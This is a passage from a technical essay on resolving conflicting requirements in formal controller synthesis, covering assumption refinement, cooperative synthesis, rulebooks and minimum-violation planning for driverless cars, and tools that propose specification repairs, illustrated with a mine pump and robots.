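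The loop also tends to keep assumptions that later ones make redundant. *Minimal Assumptions Refinement for GR(1) Specifications* (Cavezza, Alrajeh and György, 2019) illustrates this with the request-and-clear system. One version of the loop first adds GF ¬clear, which is insufficient, and then adds G(¬valid → X ¬clear), which means that whenever *valid* is off, *clear* is off at the next step. The second assumption is sufficient on its own, so the first restricts the environment unnecessarily. The paper's algorithm records which counter-strategies each assumption excludes, and it deletes an assumption if the others exclude all the same counter-strategies.

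They compared three searches on six unrealisable specifications, running each for 24 hours. The plain search never deletes an assumption, the minimal search deletes every redundant one, and the hybrid search pursues each candidate both with and without its redundant assumptions. The table gives the number of repairs found, with the most common number of added assumptions in brackets.

| Specification | Plain | Minimal | Hybrid |
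|---|---|---|---|
| Bus with 2 master devices | 84 (4) | 59 (2) | 229 (2) |
| Bus with 4 master devices | 48 (4) | 24 (3) | 93 (4) |
| Bus with 8 master devices | 10 (4) | 0 | 3 (4) |
| Colour-sorting robot | 28 (5) | 22 (1) | 59 (6) |
| Self-balancing robot | 896 (3) | 483 (2) | 680 (2) |
| Humanoid robot | 150 (3) | 36 (1) | 164 (2) |

The plain and hybrid searches repaired all six specifications and the minimal search repaired five, but most candidates failed. The plain search's success rate ranged from 10 of 287 candidates for the largest bus to 896 of 1,980 for the self-balancing robot. The totals are somewhat inflated because Cavezza and colleagues counted differently worded versions of the same formula separately.

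A "repair" in these figures is a consistent set of assumptions that makes the specification realisable. Nobody measured how many of the assumptions were true of a real bus or robot. A short repair can still assume a lot about the environment. For the bus with four master devices, the minimal search found a single sufficient assumption, that whenever the bus is not ready, it will be ready at the next step. A bus that sometimes takes two steps to become ready would violate this assumption, though it could still satisfy the one that Alur and colleagues had deleted and recovered.

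### A convenient assumption may be false

The loop ends when the specification becomes realisable, whether or not the new assumption is true. If the engineers accept "there is never any methane", the tool produces a controller with a valid proof, but that controller may ignore the methane sensor. Chatterjee and colleagues make the same point about their cancel signal, which a controller would ignore if its specification assumed that the signal never came. The conflict that the tool had reported as an error during design would then show up only in the mine, when methane reaches a running pump.

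There may be no true assumption to add. Brizzio et al. (2021) criticise assumption-only repair because it overlooks faults in the existing assumptions and guarantees, and their own tool can change both. Repairing Singapore's conflicting driving rules with assumptions alone would mean assuming that nobody ever parks badly beside a double white line, which no city can rely on.

One response is to prefer weaker assumptions, because a weaker assumption holds in every environment where a stronger one does, and possibly in others. The assumption that the dangers never coincide is therefore safer than the assumption that there is never any methane, though it may still be false.

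A better reply is to treat each assumption as an operating condition that someone has to maintain and check. The mine's owners can install enough ventilation to make the no-coincidence assumption true, much as a driverless car's operator keeps the car inside its operational design domain. They can also monitor the assumption while the pump is in service, which only requires comparing two sensors at every step. But by the time the monitor detects a coincidence, the pump can no longer keep both guarantees. To give the miners time to leave, the monitor has to react to an earlier sign, such as water starting to rise while methane is present.

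Liveness assumptions are harder to monitor because they set no deadline, so a monitor would never raise an alarm. The owners could instead assume that methane always clears within 30 minutes, which they can check with a timer. This assumption is stronger and so more likely to be false, but the owners would find out when it failed.

Monitoring also needs a planned response to a broken assumption. The pump could switch to a fallback controller, or its software could replace the assumption with a weaker one, as Georgescu and colleagues propose.

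### The robot in the doorway

A controller can also cause an assumption to fail, as the coach did by injuring a player. *Synthesizing Cooperative Reactive Mission Plans* (Ehlers, Könighofer and Bloem, 2015) describes a robot that must patrol two rooms joined by a door. Its specification assumes that the door is open infinitely often but never opens while the robot is standing just inside it. The robot can satisfy this specification by waiting indefinitely just inside the closed door. The second assumption then forbids the door to open, so the first assumption fails and the robot no longer has to patrol. The strict implication in GR(1) does not prevent this, because patrolling is a liveness guarantee.

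The environment can satisfy the first assumption by leaving the door open and the second by leaving it closed, but it cannot satisfy both if the robot never moves. Checking each assumption separately would miss this conflict. Chatterjee and colleagues avoid such combinations by requiring that the environment be able to satisfy the derived assumption whatever the system does. Alur and colleagues' loop checks only that the assumptions are consistent, and the two door assumptions pass that check because both can hold if the robot moves away.

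Standard synthesis tools do produce such controllers. The GR(1) algorithm builds up its set of winning positions in rounds and gives priority to moves that it finds early. A position in which the environment has no permitted move counts as a win immediately, so the algorithm may find it before a position that brings the robot closer to its goal. The algorithm also does not distinguish between waiting for a door and blocking it. Ehlers and colleagues synthesised a controller for a robot on a grid of 15 by 8 squares with a moving obstacle that could be a person. From many positions, the robot trapped the obstacle in a corner and never went on to its goal.

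Maoz and Ringert (2016) evaluated 79 specifications in *On Well-Separation of GR(1) Specifications* and found that this kind of loophole is "a common problem". Engineers could close each one with an exception, such as letting the door stay shut while the robot stands beside it. But Ehlers and colleagues point out that such cases can be numerous and hard to find.

Their solution is *cooperative synthesis*. A cooperative controller satisfies its specification in the ordinary sense and also ensures that, at every point in every run, some continuation remains in which the environment satisfies all its assumptions. The robot may stand at the door for a while but not for ever. To find such a controller, the algorithm first removes every system move that would leave the environment without a permitted move. It then keeps only positions from which each of the environment's liveness conditions can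 still be reached, and discards waiting positions from which the robot could never make progress.

The extra conditions leave the problem in the same complexity class, but they can make synthesis much slower. On the small grid, synthesis took 1.3 seconds instead of 0.8. On a 32-by-32 maze with a door, it took 464 seconds instead of 28 and used almost three times as much memory.

A cooperative controller does not always exist, because the environment may be able to trap itself whatever the robot does. The condition is also fairly lenient, since a robot that leaves a person only one way out of a corner is still cooperative, even if the person is unlikely to find it. *Kind Controllers and Fast Heuristics for Non-Well-Separated GR(1) Specifications* (Gorenstein, Maoz and Ringert, 2024) shows how to synthesise "kind" controllers, which never prevent the environment from satisfying any of its assumptions.

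Neither kind of controller helps if an assumption was false from the start. Even with a cooperative pump controller, high water and methane can occur together.

### An unchanged guarantee in fewer situations

Adding an assumption leaves the text of every guarantee unchanged but weakens the specification as a whole, because the controller has to meet the guarantees in fewer situations. The repaired specification permits every behaviour the original did, as well as behaviours in which the new assumption fails and a guarantee is violated. A successful repair must add at least one such behaviour, because otherwise the specification would be equivalent to the original and still unrealisable.

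The miners are as safe as they were under the original wording, provided the two dangers never coincide in their mine. If both can occur at once, the specification no longer protects the miners when the danger is greatest.

For the pump, assuming that high water and methane never occur together weakens the specification more than rewriting the high-water guarantee to exempt steps with methane. If the two never coincide, the exemption never applies, and both repairs require the same as the original guarantees. If they do coincide, the assumption has failed, and the specification stops constraining the pump from then on. With the rewritten guarantee, the pump must still stay off whenever there is methane and run at high water whenever the air is clear. Owners who keep the guarantee unchanged can therefore end up with a less protective specification than owners who amend it.

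## Rank the requirements in advance and violate the least important

The amended high-water guarantee, which exempts steps with methane, in effect ranks the methane guarantee above the high-water one. The mine's owners can write that order down and argue about it before anyone goes underground. Some researchers would rank every requirement this way. They expect conflicts however carefully engineers choose their assumptions, because other people break rules, sensors fail, and requirements come from many sources. When a conflict occurs, the system will break some requirement whether or not anyone has chosen which. A written order at least lets people outside the developer inspect the choice beforehand.

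In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019), Censi, Slutsky and colleagues describe a method they developed for nuTonomy's driverless cars that applies this view without exception. No situation counts as infeasible, so even if every possible outcome is catastrophic, the car has to choose the least catastrophic one.

### Violation scores and rulebooks

In this method, a *rule* is a function that assigns a *violation score* to each possible outcome. A score of zero means full compliance, and higher scores mean worse violations. The choice of function determines what the car does once it can no longer comply. If a speed-limit rule scores 1 for any speeding and 0 otherwise, a car that has already exceeded the limit cannot improve its score by slowing down. Censi and colleagues prefer to score the time spent above the limit, or that time multiplied by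 the largest excess. For collisions with people, they suggest scoring the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, so that a car still brakes when it cannot avoid hitting someone.

A *rulebook* is a finite set of rules with a *preorder*, an order of priority in which some rules may share a rank and others may have no ranking relative to each other. Outcome *x* is at least as good as outcome *y* if every rule on which *x* does worse is outweighed by a more important rule on which *x* does better. In symbols, for every rule r:

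if r(x) > r(y), there is a rule r′ ranked above r with r′(x) < r′(y).

If the rulebook ranks all its rules in a single order, the comparison becomes *lexicographic*. The outcome with the lower score on the top rule is preferred, whatever the other scores are. If the outcomes tie on that rule, their scores on the next rule are compared, and so on.

One rule could count the steps at which the pump runs just after methane, and another could count the steps at which it is idle just after high water. Ranking the methane rule first gives the repair that amends the high-water guarantee, and reversing the order gives the other repair, in which the pump runs in methane.

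### A car behind a broken-down vehicle

Suppose a vehicle has broken down in front of a driverless car. The car can wait behind it, cross the lane line to pass with a full gap, or stay in its lane and pass too closely. None of these plans leads to a collision. The scores below are illustrative.

| Plan | Clearance (cm short of the required gap) | Lane-keeping (seconds over the line) | Progress (minutes of delay) |
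|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Cross the line | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Squeeze past | 40 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the order is clearance, then lane-keeping, then progress. The clearance rule excludes squeezing past, the lane-keeping rule excludes crossing the line, and the car waits. The length of the delay doesn't affect this choice, so the car would wait ten hours if nobody removed the blocking vehicle. If progress ranks above lane-keeping, the car crosses the line.

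The usual alternative is a *weighted sum*, which multiplies each score by a weight and adds up the results. With weights of 0.5 per centimetre, 1.9 per second over the line and 1 per minute of delay, the sum is 10 for waiting, 9.5 for crossing and 20 for squeezing past, so the car crosses. If the lane-keeping weight rises from 1.9 to 2.1, the sum for crossing becomes 10.5 and the car waits. It is hard to justify choosing one of these weights over the other. Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026), in *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic*, add that suitable weights depend heavily on the scenario and that people easily misinterpret them.

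One advantage of a weighted sum is that a long enough delay can justify crossing. With the weight of 2.1, the car crosses once the expected delay exceeds ten and a half minutes, roughly as a patient human driver would. Under a lexicographic order that puts lane-keeping above progress, the car never crosses, however long the delay. Splitting the progress rule fixes this, with avoiding a short delay ranked low and avoiding a complete blockage ranked high. Censi and colleagues do this in their version of the example, ranking a rule against being blocked first and a rule about path length last.

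### Leaving some rules unranked

Engineers may be unable to agree on a complete order. Suppose they rank progress first but don't rank clearance and lane-keeping relative to each other. Crossing the line and squeezing past are both better than waiting. Crossing does worse than squeezing past on lane-keeping, while squeezing past does worse on clearance. The two plans tie on progress, the only higher-ranked rule, so neither is at least as good as the other and they are *incomparable*.

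Censi and colleagues see an incomplete ranking of the rules as a strength, on the maxim that "good specifications specify little". But the car still has to do something, so in their scheme the developers add priorities until the ranking is complete. The developers therefore decide any contested safety question that the rulebook leaves open.

Censi and colleagues prove that developers can refine a rulebook in three ways without reversing any existing strict preference between outcomes. Developers can add a priority between unranked rules, merge rules of equal rank into one score, or add a new rule below all the others. National regulations could therefore set the priorities that concern safety and liability, as Censi and colleagues recommend, and manufacturers could settle the rest.

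In one experiment, changing a single priority changed which vehicle a car would hit. Planning software was driving the car at 9.5 metres per second when two slow vehicles suddenly appeared about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane and both moving towards it. The car could not stop in time. When the rulebook ranked all collisions equally, the car swerved into the opposite lane, where it had more distance to brake and would hit the other vehicle at a lower speed. When the rulebook ranked collisions for which the car was at fault above the rest, the car stayed in its lane, where the impact would be harder. A written ranking lets people see such a choice, but they may still object to it.

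### Minimum-violation planning

A ranking is useful only if software can find the plan that it favours. *Minimum-violation planning* searches for a plan that breaks the rules as little as possible, putting the most important rules first. *Incremental Sampling-based Algorithm for Minimum-violation Motion Planning* (Reyes Castro, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2013) presents an early method for vehicles that must reach a destination, and so cannot satisfy their rules by waiting for ever.

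The method scores a violation by the shortest total time that would have to be deleted from the journey for the rest to comply, multiplied by a weight. For example, if a car drives on the wrong side for eight seconds and the weight is 1, the score is 8. Each line crossing instead adds a fixed amount to the score. The method adds up the scores within each priority class, compares these totals lexicographically in order of priority, and uses travel time to break ties.

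The algorithm builds a tree of possible routes by repeating four steps:

1. It picks a random position and heading for the car.
2. It finds earlier points nearby from which the car could drive there without hitting an obstacle.
3. It connects the new point to the tree by the route with the least violation so far.
4. It reconnects the neighbouring points through the new one wherever that reduces their violation.

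As the number of points grows, the best route in the tree converges to the optimum with probability 1, but a car in traffic can't wait for that. In one simulation, the best route had a violation score of 28.3 after 60 seconds of computing and 1.6 after 120 seconds. A car that set off with the earlier route would have broken the rules far more than necessary. The later route was also much longer, because under this order any reduction in violation outweighs any amount of travel time.

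Weights still matter inside a class. Reyes Castro and colleagues put driving on the wrong side (weight 1) and crossing a dotted line (weight 10) in the same class. When the car had to pass two obstacles, it stayed on the wrong side between them because that scored 84.1, lower than the 87.4 for returning to its lane. Without the rule against crossing, equivalent to a weight of 0, the car had returned to its lane, so the choice changes at some weight between 0 and 10.

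The method also worked outside simulation, on a golf cart with laser range finders that drove at about 10 km/h on the campus of the National University of Singapore. The cart used the oncoming lane to overtake a stalled car and then returned to its own lane, although cutting through the oncoming lane would have been shorter.

### Relaxing rules from the bottom up

Xiao, Mehdipour and colleagues (2021), in *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving*, use a more detailed model of the vehicle, with limits on its steering, braking and acceleration. They sort the rules into priority classes, with no pair left unranked, and the algorithm then works upwards:

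1. It looks for a path that obeys every rule.
2. If there is none, it relaxes the lowest class and looks for a path that breaks those rules as little as possible.
3. If that fails too, it relaxes the second-lowest class alone, then the lowest two together, then the third-lowest alone, and so on until it finds a path.

With *N* classes, the algorithm tries at most 2ᴺ combinations and stops at the first that works. Each combination requires solving a series of small optimisation problems, one for each moment of the journey, and each problem usually takes less than a hundredth of a second.

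In one simulated scenario, a car approached a parked vehicle from which a pedestrian had just emerged, and no path obeyed every rule. The algorithm relaxed the minimum-speed rule, the only rule in the lowest class, and produced a path in which the car stopped behind the parked vehicle. This was the best path by Xiao and colleagues' definition, but they remarked that it might not be desirable. They relaxed the lane-keeping and comfort rules as well and obtained a path around the vehicle.

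The car in the table waits for the same reason. Xiao and colleagues solved the problem by overruling their ranking after they saw its result, but a car on the road cannot do this. This is a good reason to test a proposed order on many scenarios before anyone agrees to it.

The algorithm can also be used to grade driving. A path fails if the algorithm can find a better one. In the same scenario, a hand-drawn path broke the rule on clearance from moving vehicles with a score of 0.01, on a scale from 0 to 1. The algorithm found an alternative that kept the full clearance, so the hand-drawn path failed. The alternative broke the minimum-speed rule with a score of 0.742, but that rule ranked lower, so its score did not count.

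The main weakness of a strict order is that a trivial gain on a high rule outweighs any loss on a lower one. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge a related problem with their test, which would fail a path even if the alternative were only slightly better. They suggest giving such paths a "provisional pass" and investigating them further.

### Hard and soft requirements

These planners choose one path for one situation, but a pump needs a controller that can respond to any sequence of signals. *Reactive Synthesis with Maximum Realizability of Linear Temporal Logic Specifications* (Dimitrova, Ghasemi and Topcu, 2019) adapts synthesis for this purpose. The designer separates the hard requirements from the soft ones. *Maximum realisability* is the problem of finding a controller that satisfies the hard requirements whatever the environment does and satisfies the soft ones as far as possible.

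In the basic version, each soft requirement has the form Gφ, where φ is a safety property. A controller's level is the highest of four that it guarantees in every behaviour. A higher level is better, which is the reverse of violation scores.

| What the controller guarantees | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|
| φ holds at every step | Gφ | (1, 1, 1) |
| φ holds at every step from some point on | FGφ | (1, 1, 0) |
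| φ holds infinitely often | GFφ | (1, 0, 0) |
| none of these | none | (0, 0, 0) |

Dimitrova and colleagues illustrate the levels with a restaurant robot. It must keep serving the VIP area and should never enter the staff office, but the key to the VIP area is in the office. A robot that enters the office only once achieves (1, 1, 0), which is better than the (1, 0, 0) of a robot that keeps going back.

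When there are several soft requirements, the method adds their values position by position and compares the totals lexicographically. Suppose two tables should each be served at the step after a request, but the robot cannot be at both at once. If it always gives the first table priority, the total is (1, 1, 1). If it serves each table infinitely often, the total is (2, 0, 0), which ranks higher. Comparing the positions from right to left would reverse this ranking, and Dimitrova and colleagues say that the better choice depends on the application.

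For the mine pump, the default choice is dangerous. Suppose both guarantees are soft and there is no no-coincidence assumption, so both signals may stay on forever. A controller that always gives priority to the methane signal achieves (1, 1, 1). A controller that alternates the pump between on and off while both signals are on satisfies each guarantee infinitely often and achieves (2, 0, 0). The default prefers the second controller, which repeatedly runs the pump in methane.

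The designer can prevent this by making the methane guarantee hard, but then the method cannot distinguish a good controller from a useless one. If the high-water and methane signals both stay on for ever, the pump must stay off for ever, and the high-water guarantee fails at every step. Every controller that keeps the methane guarantee therefore has the value (0, 0, 0), including one that never runs the pump. The designer could split the high-water guarantee into two soft requirements, one for high water in clear air and one for high water with methane. The method would then rank a controller higher if it satisfied the clear-air requirement completely, which is possible, but that requirement is the amended guarantee that engineers had already written by hand.

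Finding the best controller is also difficult, because *n* soft requirements have 4ⁿ combinations of levels, which is over a million for ten requirements. To avoid testing each combination, Dimitrova and colleagues limit the controller to a fixed number of internal states and convert the question into a *MaxSAT* problem, a list of logical clauses in which some are compulsory and the others have weights. A solver then looks for the assignment of true and false that satisfies all the compulsory clauses and the greatest total weight of the others. If the result is not good enough, they allow more states and try again.

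Beyond a certain size, a larger controller cannot do better, but that size is usually far too large to reach. In practice the search stops at a time limit or at a satisfactory value, and a larger controller might have done better. Each level corresponds to an LTL formula, so engineers can easily see exactly which weaker requirement the controller still guarantees, which they could not learn from a weighted total.

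### Packing a ranking into one number

Driving rules need finer distinctions than four levels. Halder and colleagues write theirs in *signal temporal logic* (STL), which can describe how quantities such as speed and distance change over time. A behaviour's *robustness* is positive when it satisfies an STL formula by some margin and negative when it violates the formula. The violation score is the magnitude of the robustness when it is negative, and zero otherwise.

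The standard robustness score for "always stay in the lane" depends only on how far the car strays at the worst moment. A car that overtakes and returns to its lane gets the same score as one that strays equally far and never returns. Halder and colleagues therefore add a term for how long the violation lasts. In one of their simulations, which used a standard measure based on duration alone, the car drove off the road and stayed there, so a poor measure can lead to bad behaviour even when the requirements are ranked sensibly.

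Halder and colleagues also prevent trivial differences from deciding between plans. Suppose one plan scores 3.005 on an important rule and 100 on a lesser one, and another plan scores 3.006 and 2. A strict comparison favours the first plan because its score on the important rule is 0.001 lower. Halder and colleagues therefore replace exact scores with a few levels, a step called *quantisation*. Exceeding the speed limit by 0.5 or 1 km/h might count as the same level, and exceeding it by 10 km/h as a higher one. Plans at the same level on one rule are then compared on the next.

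Because the levels are whole numbers with a maximum, a computer can store them side by side in one binary number, with the most important rule in the leftmost bits. In Halder and colleagues' example, a car again approaches a broken-down vehicle. Collision has levels 0 and 1 and needs one bit, progress has levels 0 to 6 and needs three, and lane-keeping has levels 0 to 3 and needs two. Shifting each level into its place gives

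packed score = 32 × collision + 4 × progress + lane-keeping.

The lowest packed score identifies the best plan. The last column of the table applies the same method with lane-keeping ranked above progress.

| Plan | Collision | Progress | Lane-keeping | Packed score | With lane-keeping above progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overtake and return to the lane | 0 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 9 |
| Overtake without returning | 0 | 1 | 2 | 6 | 17 |
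| Go furthest without returning | 0 | 1 | 3 | 7 | 25 |
| Stay in the lane | 0 | 5 | 0 | 20 | 5 |
| Collide | 1 | 4 | 0 | 48 | 36 |

With progress above lane-keeping, the car overtakes and returns. With the two rules swapped, it stays behind the vehicle.

The packed score is a weighted sum, but nobody has to tune its weights, because each one is larger than the highest total the lower rules could reach together. For example, progress and lane-keeping can add at most 27, so they can never outweigh a collision, which adds 32.

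Quantisation only partly solves the problem of trivial gains. If a threshold lies between 3.005 and 3.006, the difference of 0.001 again determines which option is chosen. Engineers also have to choose the thresholds, although they no longer have to choose weights.

Halder and colleagues tested the effect of the number of violation levels on 10,000 random problems, each with eight ranked rules. With more levels, the results came closer to those of an exact lexicographic comparison. In one problem with five levels per rule, the planner satisfied the third rule, which the exact solution could not, by breaking the second more than necessary. They count this as an error, but it is also the kind of compromise that critics of a strict order want. Adding levels reduces such departures from the exact solution but makes the planner sensitive to tiny differences again.

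### The driving scenarios

The packed score jumps from one whole number to another, so methods that follow a smooth slope to the minimum do not work. Halder and colleagues' planner instead simulates many random sequences of steering and acceleration, then samples more narrowly around those with low scores. It does this 20 times, starting with 1,000 samples and ending with 100. On the 10,000 test problems, for which they could calculate the true optimum, the planner's packed score was on average 0.26 per cent above the optimum, compared with 4.13 per cent for an earlier version.

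They then ran the planner on 1,750 traffic scenarios from CommonRoad, a benchmark collection for motion planning, with 12 ranked rules. The vehicle's physical limits and collision avoidance came first, followed by making way for ambulances and keeping a safe distance. Lane-keeping and right of way were in the middle, and comfort and punctuality at the bottom. The top two rules had a single violation level and the other ten had 31 each, so the packed score takes 52 bits.

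One scenario combined several conflicts. The car needed to turn left at a busy junction while an ambulance approached from behind and an impatient driver waited to cut in. The car moved aside for the ambulance, returned to its lane, braked hard when the other driver pulled out, and then followed that driver through the junction.

The standard way to handle a ranking is to optimise one rule at a time from the top, holding each result fixed while optimising the next. In Halder and colleagues' version, the search found no feasible plan in 51.3 per cent of the scenarios. In the rest, the standard approach and the packed score found plans of almost the same quality, but the standard approach took 4.9 seconds on average, compared with 0.38 for the packed score.

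They also compared their sampling method with five other solvers, each of which evaluated about the same number of samples. Their method did at least as well as the strongest solver in 74.2 per cent of scenarios, and at least as well as the weakest in 93.1 per cent. In about a quarter of scenarios, the strongest solver found a plan with a lower score, so a "minimum-violation" plan is only the least bad plan that the software found in time.

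These results come from simulations in which the planner predicted that other road users would keep a constant velocity. Halder and colleagues have yet to test the method on real roads. The planner is also too slow for the simulated schedule, because it needed 0.38 seconds per plan on a powerful workstation and the simulated car started a new plan every 0.2 seconds.

The order of the 12 rules has the same flaw as Xiao and colleagues' ranking. Lane-keeping is above punctuality, and the rule about keeping traffic flowing does not apply behind a slow vehicle in the same lane. A car with these rules would therefore wait behind a broken-down vehicle indefinitely, although it overtakes in Halder and colleagues' worked example. In their design, a safety operator or an automatic checker should approve any plan that deliberately breaks a rule. Without approval, the car carries out a fail-safe manoeuvre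 that at least avoids a collision.

### Conflicts that nobody foresaw

A ranking partly answers the objection that no list can cover every conflict, because the people writing it only have to list the rules, not the ways they might clash. Twelve rules can be broken in 4,095 different combinations, and Halder and colleagues argue that writing an exception for every combination is often intractable. A single ranking covers them all, including combinations nobody anticipated.

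A ranking cannot cover a consideration that is missing from it. Censi and colleagues reported that nuTonomy's software used about 15 rules and estimated that covering all the rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including one against scaring farm animals. If engineers discover a missing safety rule after deployment, it probably belongs near the top of the ranking. The proof that new rules leave existing preferences intact applies only to rules added at the bottom. A rule inserted higher up can reverse choices that regulators have already inspected, so someone would have to check them again.

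Even the pump's two-rule ranking doesn't account for where the miners are. Putting methane first is sensible if they can escape from rising water. But if a rockfall has trapped them below the waterline, the ranking would still keep the pump off, which would certainly drown them, whereas running it in methane would only risk an explosion.

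## Let engineers choose among repairs that a tool proposes

People who write a ranking commit to it before they see what it leads to. When Xiao and colleagues found that theirs left a car stopped behind a parked vehicle, they relaxed two more groups of rules by hand. Some researchers would make reviewing the result in this way the normal procedure. In their approach, software explains why the requirements conflict and lists changes that would resolve it. An engineer responsible for the system then accepts one of the changes, or none, before deployment.

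The main argument for letting engineers choose is that a specification leaves out most of what matters to the choice. A synthesis tool treats *methane* and *highwater* only as variable names. The engineer knows that methane can explode, and at design time can also ask the miners, run tests and take a week to decide. However, this approach only helps with conflicts that somebody finds before deployment.

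### Finding the guarantees that conflict

A real specification may have dozens of guarantees, so the engineer first needs to know which of them conflict. *Unrealizable Cores for Reactive Systems Specifications* (Maoz and Shalom, 2021) defines an unrealisable core as a set of guarantees that is unrealisable but becomes realisable if the engineer removes any one of them. This definition is stricter than the one given earlier.

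A simple way to find a core is to leave out one guarantee at a time. If the rest is still unrealisable, that guarantee stays out; otherwise it goes back in. This works because adding guarantees to an unrealisable specification never makes it realisable.

If the mine pump specification omits the no-coincidence assumption, each guarantee is realisable on its own, so both go back into the specification and belong to the core.

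The extended pump specification has a third guarantee, that high water always clears eventually. Suppose the specification still includes the falling-water assumption but not the assumption that methane keeps clearing.

| Guarantees kept | Realisable? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| High-water and methane | no | both signals can arrive at once |
| Methane and clearing | no | constant methane keeps the pump off, so the water can stay high |
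| High-water and clearing | yes | the pump can run all the time |
| Any one alone | yes | the pump can stay on, or stay off |

There are now two cores, and the order of the tests determines which one we find. We find the core of methane and clearing if we leave out the high-water guarantee first, and the other core if we start with the clearing guarantee. An engineer who saw only the first core might add the assumption that methane keeps clearing, but the specification would still be unrealisable.

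Maoz and Shalom's algorithm therefore finds every core. Once it has one, it removes each guarantee in that core from the full specification, one at a time. If the remaining specification is realisable, the removed guarantee belongs to every core. If not, the remaining specification contains another core, and the algorithm searches there.

For the pump, only the methane guarantee belongs to both cores, so it is the only one that an engineer could change on its own to make the specification realisable. An engineer who wanted to change as few guarantees as possible would therefore let the pump run in methane. To keep the methane guarantee, the engineer would have to weaken both of the others.

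Maoz and Shalom also analyse a three-floor lift much like the one that Alur and colleagues repaired by assuming that someone keeps pressing a button. All six of its cores contain the rule against going up without a request. This directs the engineer to that rule, although the actual fault may be the missing assumption about buttons, which never appears in a core because cores list only guarantees.

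They tested the method on 40 unrealisable specifications that students had written for Lego robots. Of these, 28 had more than one core and five had at least 50. Four of those five had at least 100, which is too many to serve as an explanation. A core typically contained about five of a specification's roughly 25 guarantees, which is a useful reduction. But the students had never written such specifications before, and nobody tested whether practising engineers found the cores helpful.

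### Playing against the environment

A core shows which guarantees conflict but not how. To find out, the engineer can play the synthesis game against the tool, which follows a counter-strategy to make the environment's moves. Shahar Maoz and Yaniv Sa'ar developed a version of this in *Counter Play-Out* (2013).

In the pump game, the tool raises both signals at the first step. The engineer switches the pump on, which breaks the methane guarantee, then goes back and leaves it off, which breaks the high-water guarantee. The clearing guarantee is harder to understand by playing the game because no single move loses. The tool keeps both signals on, the same state keeps repeating, and the engineer has to recognise that this repetition is the failure.

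Playing the game also helps the engineer decide what kind of repair to look for. If the tool's moves could never happen in this mine, an assumption is missing. If they could, a guarantee or the mine itself has to change.

### Changing a number

Many safety requirements contain numerical limits, and sometimes only a limit is wrong. Ghosh, Sadigh and colleagues (2016), in *Diagnosis and Repair for Synthesis from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, repair such limits in STL formulas. They use *model predictive control*, in which the controller plans a short way ahead, carries out the first action and then plans again. Their software turns the requirements and a model of the vehicle into a list of inequalities. If no plan satisfies them all, the repair proceeds as follows:

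1. A solver finds a group of inequalities that no plan can satisfy together, but that becomes satisfiable without any one of its members. This is the numerical counterpart of a core.
2. The tool traces the group back to limits in the requirements. The designer can set which limits may change and how much each change should count.
3. The tool adds a *slack* to each inequality that may change, so that f ≤ 0 becomes f ≤ s, where s is zero or more.
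4. The solver looks for a plan with the smallest weighted total of slack. If there is none, the tool returns to the first step to find more limits to relax.
5. The largest slack that a limit needs at any moment becomes the change to that limit.

In one example, two cars start one metre from the centre of a crossing, on roads at right angles. The controlled car must accelerate at between 1.5 and 2.5 m/s². The two cars must never both be inside a box that extends half a metre from the centre in each direction. No plan satisfies both requirements. The smallest repair shrinks the box by 0.26 metres on one side and 0.07 metres on another. The alternative keeps the box and lowers the minimum acceleration to 0.68 m/s², so the controlled car arrives after the other has left.

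Ghosh and colleagues rank the second repair below the first because its slack is 0.82 and the first repair's total is 0.33. But this compares metres with metres per second squared. If the specification gave accelerations as multiples of gravity, the second repair's slack would be about 0.08 and it would rank first. An engineer who sees both options can ignore the totals and keep the full safety margin.

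The larger tests covered two driving tasks and an aircraft's power supply.

| Task | Conflict | Proposed change |
|---|---|---|
| Changing lanes | the car cannot finish before another car reaches it | acceleration limit from 1 to 3.5, speed limit from 1 to 1.54 |
| Turning left | the light turns red while the car waits for oncoming traffic | acceleration limit from 1 to 11.9, speed limit from 1 to 2.42 |
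| Rerouting aircraft power | an essential circuit loses power for 160 ms, over its limit of 100 ms | switches respond within 40 ms, not 80, or the outage limit rises to 160 ms |

The proposed left turn is unrealistic for a real car. If the units are metric, as in the crossing example, its acceleration of 11.9 m/s² is greater than that of gravity. The solver accepted it because the designers had ruled out changes to the traffic-light rules and had modelled the car as a moving point without tyres. In many places, the law lets a car already in the junction finish its turn, but adding this exception to the requirements would take more than changing a number.

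The aircraft repair is more useful because each option is a decision that engineers could make. When the right-hand generator fails, the controller must wait for one switch to open before it closes another, so two delays of 80 ms add up to 160 ms. The engineers could buy faster switches or find out whether the equipment on that circuit tolerates a longer outage. The whole analysis took 326 seconds.

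Some repairs satisfy the formula but defeat its purpose. In another example, a stationary car must travel at at least 0.5 m/s from the first moment if a rival starts at 0.5 m/s or more. The rival starts at 0.55 m/s. If the designer's weights favour changing the assumption, the tool raises the rival's threshold to 0.56 m/s, so the requirement no longer applies to this rival. If they favour changing the guarantee, the tool lowers the required speed to −0.01 m/s, which a parked car satisfies. The tool can also change times, and it then proposes starting the speed requirement after 0.6 seconds, the only one of the three repairs that an engineer should accept.

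Ghosh and colleagues prove that their repair makes planning possible again at the moment it failed. The proof does not cover the rest of the journey, so the engineer still has to test the new limits over complete trips.

### Revising a robot's mission

Sometimes engineers must remove a condition from a requirement because changing a number will not repair it. Kim, Fainekos and Sankaranarayanan (2014), in *On the Minimal Revision Problem of Specification Automata*, study a robot with a known map and no opponent, so the only question is whether some route completes its mission. They represent the mission as an *automaton*, a diagram of stages joined by arrows, where each arrow has conditions that the robot must meet to follow it.

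In their example, a robot must visit areas 2, 3 and 4 in turn and then return to area 1 without entering area 2 again. The map allows this. But a fast robot cannot follow its planned path exactly, so the planner enlarges the areas to avoid and shrinks the areas to visit. Every route from area 4 to area 1 then passes through the enlarged area 2. The user still sees the original map and cannot tell why the mission failed.

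A revision may delete conditions from the arrows, but it may not add stages, arrows or conditions. The best revision deletes the fewest conditions. To find it, the tool builds a graph of every combination of map position and mission stage, and labels each step with the conditions that block it. It then searches for a route to a final stage and a loop back to that stage, so that the robot can continue forever.

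This resembles finding the shortest route on a road map, which computers do quickly, except that each deleted condition counts only once toward the total, even if the deletion helps at several points on the route. Kim and colleagues prove that this makes the problem NP-hard, and their exact method could handle only small cases.

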